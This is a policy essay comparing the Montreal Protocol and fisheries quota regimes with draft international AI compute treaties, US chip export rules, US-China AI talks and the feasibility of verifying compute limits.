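The finding may come from how the data were compiled. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that many of the emission figures were estimates that the compilers had used to fill gaps. These estimates overstated the cuts and seem to have created the link with income. If a compiler estimates each missing figure from the size of the economy, for example, large economies can appear to make large cuts whatever they did. When Wagner used the figures that governments had reported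 to UNEP, the straight line disappeared.

Murdoch and Sandler (2009) replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* that governments in the 1980s had only the older dataset to respond to. They also thought the UNEP figures might be misleading, because producers probably stockpiled CFCs before converting their factories. The stockpiling is a fair concern, but their first point is only about what governments believed about one another's cuts, so it doesn't resolve Wagner's doubt about whether the cuts took place.

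Better data might not settle the matter either, because a treaty can also produce larger cuts in richer countries. If a country with an income of 100 uses 10 tonnes of CFCs and a country with an income of 200 uses 20, a 50 percent cut removes 5 tonnes in the first and 10 in the second. Governments also knew by the late 1980s that limits were coming, so the treaty may still have prompted the cuts they made before the deadlines.

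Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, tested ratification instead of emissions and rejected free-riding as a motive in states' decisions. The ozone problem may never have tempted many states to free-ride, or the trade bans and the Multilateral Fund may have removed the temptation, as they were meant to. The result fits either explanation.

### What the treaty added

The EPA's projections show the limits of national interest. If the United States had acted alone, it would have delayed the damage, but growing use elsewhere would still have destroyed half the ozone layer by 2100. Barrett's case for the rules is that the trade bans and the Fund gave developing countries a reason to join before they had built large CFC industries. Sunstein largely agreed. He thought developing countries had needed payments, and that European governments, which wanted only a freeze in 1987,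 would have cut less without an agreement.

National measures had also stopped reducing world output by then. Production of the two main CFCs fell by about 3.5 percent a year from 1974 to 1982, as the United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans. It then grew by 6.15 percent a year from 1983 to 1987, according to *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003). At that rate, output would double in less than 12 years.

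Some of this growth may have been a response to the coming treaty. Auffhammer and colleagues suspected that producers were making more CFCs to secure larger baselines. They treated the United States and the rest of the world (mainly Europe and Japan) as two players and estimated how each responded to the other's output before 1975, from 1975 to 1982 and from 1983 to 1987. They allowed for the size of the economies and the price of oil. The two players behaved differently in the last period, and the net effect was higher world output.

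There are only five years of data for that period, so it's easy to mistake some other change for strategy. But if the finding is right, choosing a baseline year that had already ended did not fully prevent manipulation, because companies could see years ahead that governments would probably choose one. It would also mean that the growth before 1987 overstates what would have happened if nobody had expected a treaty.

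The prospect of limits also affected the search for CFC substitutes. DuPont scaled back its search in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely, and revived it in 1986. Before the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987, there were few patents and articles on substitutes, and their numbers were not rising. Within about three years of the signing, both had multiplied.

Edward Parson's 2003 history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, attributed much of the Protocol's success to its expert panels. Before the treaty, nobody outside the industry knew enough to challenge its claims about what was possible. Parson's article *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes two studies that relied on industry surveys and interviews. The Rand Corporation concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25 percent at any price,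 and the National Academy of Sciences put the maximum at 50 percent. The United States had ended nearly all its CFC use by 1996.

The Protocol's technology panel recruited engineers from companies that used CFCs, who knew which processes could run without these chemicals. When the panel reported that larger cuts were feasible, governments tightened the limits. This gave companies more reason to develop alternatives, and the panel could report further progress the next time.

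New science pushed governments in the same direction. In *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, a chapter of the same history, Parson describes how, in the year after the signing, scientists confirmed large ozone losses and calls to eliminate CFCs then spread. Rich countries might have eliminated CFCs on this evidence without a treaty, but it seems much less likely that nearly every other country would have accepted binding dates for doing the same.

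### Simulations of a world without the Protocol

Atmospheric scientists have modeled what would have happened if CFC use had kept growing. The best-known simulation, by Newman, Oman and colleagues in 2009, assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3 percent a year. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17 percent of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67 percent.

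The result depends heavily on the growth rate. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, estimated a rate instead of assuming one, using data on about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988, before the treaty took effect. A country's CFC production rose with income up to about $16,000 per person, in 1986 dollars, and then fell. Most of the world was far below that level, so they projected that production would triple over fifty years without the Protocol.

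Production that triples in fifty years grows by about 2.2 percent a year. Growth of 3 percent a year would multiply it by 4.4 over the same period, and the mid-1980s rate of 6.15 percent would multiply it by about 20.

All these projections assume that nobody reacts to the damage. In Newman and colleagues' scenario, CFC purchases keep growing every year even as two-thirds of the ozone layer disappears. People would probably have responded much sooner. In the 1970s, American consumers cut their purchases of spray cans by more than half in response to a hypothesis that was still unconfirmed.

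The simulations are good evidence of what unlimited CFC use would do to the atmosphere, but poor evidence of how much the treaty achieved, because the modellers choose the emissions before they run the model. A fairer comparison would be with a world in which governments acted late and separately, but nobody knows how late they would have acted or how little they would have coordinated.

### Scores for fisheries organisations

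*Failing the high seas* (Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly, 2010) scored 18 regional fisheries management organisations on two measures. The organisations averaged 57 percent for how well their rules and procedures matched a list of best practices, and 49 percent for the condition of their fish stocks. About two-thirds of the stocks were depleted or overexploited.

The scores describe the situation more than 15 years ago, and they can't show why it was so bad. An organisation might score poorly on its stocks because its rules were weak, or because fleets had fished those stocks down before it had any rules.

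More recent figures are better for some fish. FAO's 2025 review of marine stocks classed 87 percent of the tuna stocks it assessed as sustainably fished, and these supplied 99 percent of tuna landings. It classed only 29 percent of deep-sea stocks as sustainably fished. The review used different stocks and definitions from the earlier figures, so the tuna result does not prove an improvement since 2010.

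Organisations with broadly similar powers manage many of these tuna and deep-sea stocks, so the differences in their results seem to owe more to circumstances than to the rules. Skipjack, which makes up more than half of the main commercial tuna catch, can breed at about a year old. Orange roughy, a deep-sea fish, may not breed until it is about 30, and a stock can take decades to recover from a few years of heavy fishing.

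Pons, Branch and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of biological, economic and management factors on tuna and billfish stock status*, compared the effects of rules and circumstances. Tuna stocks were in worse condition if the fish were valuable and long-lived, if the stock had been small to begin with, and if fleets had fished it hard for a long time. Rules also mattered. Among overfished stocks, those with an enforced total allowable catch recovered fastest, ahead of those managed with closed seasons or minimum sizes.

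### The recovery of eastern bluefin tuna

The bluefin tuna fishery in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean had nearly every disadvantage. The fish are long-lived and extremely valuable, and dozens of governments belong to ICCAT, whose members can object to its decisions.

For years the results were bad, as one would expect. ICCAT set a limit of 29,500 tonnes for 2007, about twice what its scientists advised. The scientists later estimated that fleets caught about 61,000 tonnes that year. In 2008 an independent review commissioned by ICCAT reported that many people regarded its management of the stock as "an international disgrace".

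In October 2009 Monaco proposed a ban on all international trade in Atlantic bluefin under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. The ban would have closed the Japanese market to Mediterranean fishers. A month later, ICCAT's members cut the limit from 22,000 tonnes in 2009 to 13,500 for 2010. CITES members rejected Monaco's proposal in March 2010 by 68 votes to 20, with 30 abstentions. ICCAT still lowered the limit again for 2011, to 12,900 tonnes.

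Members also made it harder to exceed the limit. They introduced the new catch documents in 2008, put observers on every large purse seiner (a vessel that encircles a whole school of fish with its net), cut the season for these vessels to about a month, reduced their fleets and inspected one another's boats.

Scientists began to see a recovery within a few years, and by 2023 the limit had risen to 40,570 tonnes. In 2021 the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the global list of threatened species, moved Atlantic bluefin from "endangered" to "least concern".

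Luck probably helped, because an unusually large number of the bluefin spawned in 2003 survived. But fleets catching 60,000 tonnes a year would probably have taken many of those fish before they could breed. A higher minimum size, in force from 2007, protected them while they were young.

It's harder to say which measure helped most, because members introduced the lower limits, the observers and the shorter season within a few years of each other. The trade threat came at the right time to explain the large cut of 2009, but scientists and campaigners had been pressing ICCAT for years, and members kept the limit low after the threat had failed. The illegal catch didn't disappear either. In 2018 Europol, the EU's police agency, reported a smuggling network that it thought handled about 2,500 tonnes of bluefin a year.

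The case still counts against the view that fisheries bodies fail simply because of what they manage. The species, its price and most of the governments involved stayed the same, while the rules and their enforcement changed.

### When states choose their own treaties

States decide which treaties to write and whether to join them, so a successful treaty may have had an easy problem to solve. Statisticians call this a selection problem. Suppose states sign strict treaties on five easy problems and weak treaties on five hard ones. Every strict treaty then succeeds and every weak one fails, even if the states would have solved the easy problems anyway. A researcher who compared the ten treaties would wrongly conclude that strictness had made the difference.

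Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high compliance with treaties is weak evidence that mild enforcement is enough. States obey most treaties, but many treaties require little more than the states would have done without them.

Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, studied the first years of the Protocol's compliance committee, when it dealt mostly with missing data. The committee invited 16 governments to explain their persistent failure to report. Four did not cooperate, and half of those it questioned produced some data at the meeting or shortly before. Victor found that the committee directly influenced governments only where they could comply fairly easily.

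In fisheries, selection can have the opposite effect and make good rules look useless, because governments often adopt strict controls only after a stock has collapsed. In 2010, some of ICCAT's toughest rules applied to one of its most depleted stocks, and someone comparing stocks that year might have concluded that tough rules don't work.

Comparing different chemicals under the same treaty reduces the problem. The pesticide methyl bromide came under the same system of limits, panels and trade bans as CFCs, but its phase-out was much slower. In a 2026 overview of the treaty, Jehn blames lobbying, especially by American farmers who said they could not do without the pesticide. They won the exemption for "critical" uses, although research had suggested that growers could replace the chemical fairly easily.

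Circumstances seem to have mattered more than rules here, since the treaty was the same and the industry was different. But the industry also changed the rules by obtaining an easier exemption than CFC users had. Victor noticed that some governments had similarly kept the compliance procedure weak because they weren't sure they could meet their own limits. States tend to write weaker rules for limits that are harder to accept, so even a comparison within one treaty can't fully separate the effects of rules from those of circumstances.

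## Draft AI agreements and caps on chip exports

Researchers can study the results of shared limits on CFCs and tuna, but no shared limit on frontier AI is in force. For AI, they can study draft agreements, written mostly by people outside government, and American export rules for AI chips. One of those rules set a quota for each of more than 100 countries, but the United States dropped it before companies had to comply.

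### A draft treaty to halt the most capable AI

One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if developers build it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades.

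Each party would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP on its territory. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of a finished model would have a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, even if the model predates the treaty. Otherwise a developer could keep improving a powerful existing model.

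Developers already train models with more compute than the ceiling allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones at that scale.

The draft also limits hardware. Any connected group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. At 40 percent of full speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a banned run on unmonitored chips would be very slow. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so a small unmonitored cluster could still do some runs that need approval.

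Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, 10^24 FLOP would achieve what 2.7 × 10^25 achieves now. They would therefore also ban some research into better training methods. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview these people and protect whistleblowers.

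An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement. It would act only by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the treaty's technical body. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a qualified majority can tighten the limits even for a party that votes against the change. The council would also have to approve surprise inspections, so either government could apparently block one. The draft partly makes up for this by supporting each government's own intelligence gathering, including by satellite.

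Only parties could own or operate AI chips in quantities that might lead to superintelligence. This restriction goes further than the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, which left outsiders free to make CFCs for themselves. If an outsider went ahead anyway, the parties could move from diplomacy and sanctions to other means of disrupting its work.

Scher and colleagues want global coverage because they think a smaller agreement would gain little time. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up within about six months if the United States stopped alone. If both countries stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

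Scher and colleagues concede that the halt would give up America's lead, forgo some useful AI and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also say governments lack the political will for it, and suggest starting with transparency measures. Whether the halt is worth these drawbacks depends largely on how dangerous one thinks continued development is. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify it, but a government that put the chance far lower, or thought a shorter pause would do, could reasonably reject their terms.

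### Chips as a reward for joining

Other proposals would let frontier development continue under supervision. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions instead of individual companies. A country would qualify if its government regulated its AI developers to an agreed standard. Members could refuse to sell AI chips to an uncertified country or to import goods made there using AI.

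Certifying a country gives its companies a reason to want proper regulation. If one careless developer caused the country to lose its certificate, every exporter there that used AI could lose foreign customers. International aviation works similarly, with audits of national safety authorities. The import ban could be hard to apply, though, because a product that AI helped to design may show no more trace of AI than electronics did of the CFC solvents used to make them.

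Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, set out in a 2025 paper, relies on chips alone. A new international agency would check each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without approved rules could not import advanced chips. Belfield modelled the agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and get access to civilian nuclear technology.

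A chip ban gives a country outside the agreement a strong reason to join only if that country can't make good chips itself or buy them elsewhere. Most countries can't, but China already designs and makes AI chips, though they are less advanced than Nvidia's best.

### Ceilings on each run, with no shares of a total

The drafts differ greatly on how much computing they would allow. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals. Four set numerical thresholds, while the rest deal mainly with verification.

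Besides the draft by Scher and colleagues, the proposals with thresholds are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The table converts their limits on computing speed into approximate numbers of H100s.

| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Cluster banned above (H100s) | Cluster supervised above (H100s) |
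|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | – | 16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s nearly ten months at 40 percent of full speed, so a ban at that level would affect only developers with very large data centres.

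The limits on cluster size slow large training runs. Even at full speed, the largest cluster that Miotti and colleagues would permit would take more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. A cluster at Aguirre's limit could finish the same run in about four months. A slower run gives other governments more time to notice it and respond.

All of these thresholds apply to a single training run or a single cluster. Suppose one country trains one model a year at 9 × 10^23 FLOP and another trains a hundred of that size. Both comply with a ceiling of 10^24, although the second country uses a hundred times as much compute. This is like limiting the size of each fishing boat without limiting the total catch. Such a ceiling makes sense if the danger comes from any one model being too capable. But if each permitted run adds a little risk, the total risk can keep growing as countries train more models.

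Scher and colleagues also include caps on the production of AI chips, as do Al Ramiah and colleagues. A cap would limit the total, but somebody would still have to decide which countries got the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's list of policy types includes neither national compute quotas nor tradable permits. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) does propose tradable computing allowances, but for companies rather than states, to cut emissions and help smaller developers.

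### The American rule that gave each country a quota

The closest real example of national quotas is the AI Diffusion rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It limited how many advanced AI chips each country could import, on the grounds that chips sold abroad might reach China or help other countries build dangerous systems.

The department sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could go on buying chips almost freely. China, Russia and about 20 other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none, and every other country got a quota.

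To add up different kinds of chips, the rule used a measure called total processing performance. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824. From 2025 to 2027, each country in the middle tier could import chips with a combined score of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s.

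Every country in that tier had the same quota, regardless of past purchases. This avoided grandfathering but gave countries with very different needs the same limit, so India could import no more than Malta. A government could roughly double its quota by agreeing to American security conditions.

Several exceptions let countries receive more chips than their quotas. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer did not count towards the quota. Large cloud companies from the United States and the 18 allies could get general approval to build data centres outside the quotas, provided they kept no more than 7 percent of their AI computing in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million H100s could therefore put 70,000 in one country, more than that country's quota.

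The rule quickly drew objections. Nvidia, which made most of the chips, called it "unprecedented and misguided". Microsoft asked for changes, warning that countries with quotas might turn to Chinese suppliers. The tiers also split the European Union. Ten members were among the favoured allies, while the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, had quotas. The European Commission protested that all EU members should be able to buy chips without limits.

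On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the dozens of countries placed in the second tier. The same month, the administration reached a preliminary deal that would reportedly let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year, ten times what the rule would have allowed over three years.

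Because the quotas never took effect, nobody knows whether they would have held. The dispute shows that countries may resent a quota even when it is larger than they currently need, as it was for most of the countries concerned. But the rule is a poor test of a negotiated agreement, because the United States chose the shares alone, accepted no limit on its own chips and wanted to preserve its lead. It acted like a supplier rationing its customers, whereas the ozone and fisheries bodies set limits for their own members.

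### What China can buy

American export controls on China began before the Diffusion rule and have outlasted it. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell China the most capable AI chips, and it also restricts sales of the machines used to make them.

The limit has moved several times since then. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the H200, which he described as Nvidia's second tier, was the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The H200 has about the same computing speed as the H100 but more memory.

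The H200 licences include something like a quota. Under rules the Commerce Department issued in January 2026, shipments of such a chip to China may not exceed half the volume sold to customers in the United States. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, so the limit may have had little effect. He thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind.

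Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries without importing chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict this. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. All five countries would have had quotas under the Diffusion rule. The new rule instead targets who uses the data centres, and the department can decide case by case.

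The rule took effect on 19 November, the day President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. China has some leverage because it supplies minerals that chipmakers need, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

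Trump has also suggested that the United States could sell China Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. That fits a policy of keeping China a step behind, which is different from an agreement that both countries will stop at the same level.

### Smuggled chips

Some chips reach China despite the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is mostly press reports, sellers' claims and online advertisements.

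Court cases give firmer figures for small parts of the trade. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At about $31,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. The smugglers bought them through companies that hid the real customer, and workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. CFC smugglers had similarly passed off new chemicals as recycled.

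Even the highest of these estimates is small compared with the millions of AI chips that companies have installed worldwide. Smuggling is an expensive and unreliable source for a country that wants to build many large data centres, but it matters much more under a treaty with low thresholds. If a banned run needs only 1,000 chips, a smuggled shipment of 5,000 is enough for five hidden clusters.

### What inspectors could verify today

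To enforce any of these drafts, governments would have to track new chips, check how known data centres use theirs and find undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that the first two were feasible with strong enough powers, but that the search for undeclared chips would fail first as thresholds fell. They considered only the technical obstacles, not the legal and political ones.

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it through packaging and testing to a data centre. If tracking failed, the governments concerned could stop production at a handful of sites.

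Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras inside a known data centre and measure its power use and network traffic, since training a large model loads the chips differently from answering users' questions. They could also ask a developer to save copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector could then repeat the training between two of these copies to check whether the declared data and method produce the second copy from the first.

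Such methods still need development, especially ones that protect a developer's secrets. Devices built into the chips might eventually report how companies use the chips, but Scher and colleagues say these devices are at an early stage and propose starting with on-site inspectors. If the inspectors can't resolve a doubt, they can have the power cut off and check that it stays off.

Undeclared chips are much harder to deal with. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it had identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of the total. It looked only for large facilities, so a thorough search should find more. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could probably trace most of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch has not linked to an owner, which would leave about a million unaccounted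 for.

Satellites can find the largest sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers are unusual for a building of that size. In one test, a program examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level. The sample was very small, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles what a hotel or supermarket has on its roof. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioners, and millions of businesses each use a similar amount of electricity.

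A comparison with the treaty thresholds shows how serious this is. The times assume that the chips run at 40 percent of full speed.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Visibility if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | Satellites can usually find it |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings |
| 100 | Nearly 10 months | Fits in a container, with no distinctive features |
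| 16 | 5 years | Supervision not required under the draft by Scher and colleagues |

A government could therefore break the 10^24 ceiling within a month at a site that satellites would probably miss. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection if the government hid them. Whistleblowers and sales records could still expose them, and other governments would rely heavily on such evidence.

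A higher ceiling is easier to verify because a violator would need a far larger site to exceed it. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 80 years on 1,000 H100s. But if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today will take 1,000 in about two years. Governments would then have to lower the ceiling to keep out the same models, and they would have to find smaller sites.

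### Voluntary promises by American companies

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for advanced AI). According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

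Some of the companies had gone further in public. Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and governments to cooperate with one another. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

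Neither the accord nor the promise about evaluators limits how much compute a company may use. They also do not bind Chinese developers, which gives American companies a reason to keep any slowdown short.

Trump has ruled out an international regulator for now. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said that people had to watch it carefully. Some American politicians want much stricter limits, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

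### The talks between the United States and China

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to begin a dialogue on AI. Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

In September he discussed AI and trade with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, before Xi's visit to Washington. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said after the visit that the two sides would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold the next round of talks in November.

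For the channel to work, the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Each government would have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. This would give each side some information about the other's developers without limiting either side.

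On 10 November Bessent said that the governments expected to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. A common test would be easier to negotiate than shares of compute because neither country would have to accept a smaller total than the other.

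Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed at their 19 November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting included this. Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

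Chip exports complicate the talks. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP in May that the atmosphere might be better if the two sides discussed chips in separate meetings. Separate meetings might help a dialogue about incidents and testing. But most of the draft treaties rely on controlling chips, so negotiators could not leave chips out of such a treaty.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He thought China was close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up, which made cooperation harder. The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place.

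## Which devices could work for frontier AI developers

Governments could write most of the devices from the Montreal Protocol and the fisheries agreements into an AI treaty. It is less clear whether they would work, because each device relied on a feature of CFCs or fish that AI may not share.

### Baselines and equal cuts

The Protocol's 1986 baseline relied on two conditions. Governments could find out how much their factories had produced in a year that had already ended, and the shares soon stopped mattering because a large baseline gives a country no advantage once every country's limit is zero.

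Suppose states A, B and C have 60, 30 and 10 units of AI computing and agree on a 20 percent cut.

| | Now | After a 20% cut | After a 20% cut, if B doubles its stock first | Equal shares of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 48 | 48 | 26.7 |
| B | 30 | 24 | 48 | 26.7 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 8 | 26.7 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 104 | 80 |

The cut preserves A's lead, since A still has twice as much computing as B. If the baseline year is in the future, B can double its stock before then and catch up with A. The same cut would then leave the three states with a total of 104 units, more than they had to begin with. If the states instead split 80 units equally, B would gain nothing by stockpiling, but A would have to cut its computing by 56 percent, while C could more than double its own.

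*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that states expecting a ban on advanced AI development might stockpile chips to keep using them unmonitored. Hiding chips could also benefit a state under a percentage cut. If the cut is 20% and B declares only 20 of its 30 units, its limit is 16. With the 10 hidden units it can run 26, two more than the 24 it could run if it declared all 30.

A baseline year in the past, such as 2025, would at least prevent anyone from buying more chips to raise their baseline. Few companies make AI chips, so their sales records could show roughly who bought what that year. The records would not include smuggled chips, and Barnett expects some states would refuse to let anyone count the chips in their military data centres.

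The other condition, that the shares soon stop mattering, would be harder to satisfy. Nobody plans to reduce AI computing to zero, so B would remain at half of A's level for as long as the treaty lasted. One of the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. China could see an equal percentage cut in the same way.

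One argument for baselines is that states need some starting point, and past use is one of the few that outsiders can check. This is a good reason for a short freeze at past levels while governments negotiate something else, but a much weaker reason to make the shares permanent.

### How better algorithms loosen a fixed limit

A tonne of CFC-11 did as much damage in 1996 as in 1986, so a 50 percent cut did not lose its effect over time. A limit on computing would, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The substitutes for CFCs also did less harm to the ozone layer, whereas a better algorithm that replaces computing produces a model that is just as capable and may be just as dangerous.

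The compute needed to reach a given performance falls over time, but estimates of the rate vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval about 1.8-fold to 6-fold). Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models that reached the same capability with different amounts of compute. It found reductions of between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but called the method "quite unreliable".

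| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to cancel a 20% cut | Yearly cut needed to stand still |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 4.6 months | 44% |
| 2.7-fold | 2.7 months | 63% |
| 10-fold | 5 weeks | 90% |
| 60-fold | 3 weeks | 98% |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a single 20 percent cut would delay capabilities by less than half a year. At the 2.7-fold annual rate, states that wanted to hold capabilities constant would have to reduce their computing allowances to less than 1 percent of the original level after five years.

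These sums assume that algorithmic progress continues at a steady rate whatever the limit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt this. Researchers had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but at around 10^16 FLOP, a small scale, the gain could be only 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year. At the scale of 2023 models, 72 percent of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. A tight limit might therefore slow algorithmic progress, because many improvements help only in large training runs. However, the strictest ceiling in the draft treaties, 10^24 FLOP, is a hundred million times larger than 10^16.

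In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that a compute limit would not stop AI development, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models. An equal cut could therefore work only as the first step in a falling schedule. It would also make sense to apply the cuts only to training. Data centres also use a lot of computing to answer users' questions, and cutting that by 63 percent every year would soon end services that nobody considers dangerous.

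### Negotiated shares of computing

Negotiated shares have lasted longest where there were few parties and each needed the others, as with Barents Sea cod. Frontier AI comes close to meeting the first condition but probably not the second, because a developer can get ahead without its rivals' help.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of the agreements that Finke surveys, may be a closer precedent. It limited warships by features that rivals could measure, such as displacement and gun diameter, and set the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan came to resent its smaller share and gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The ratio had held for more than a decade among powers that distrusted one another, but battleships took years to build and were easy for rivals to see.

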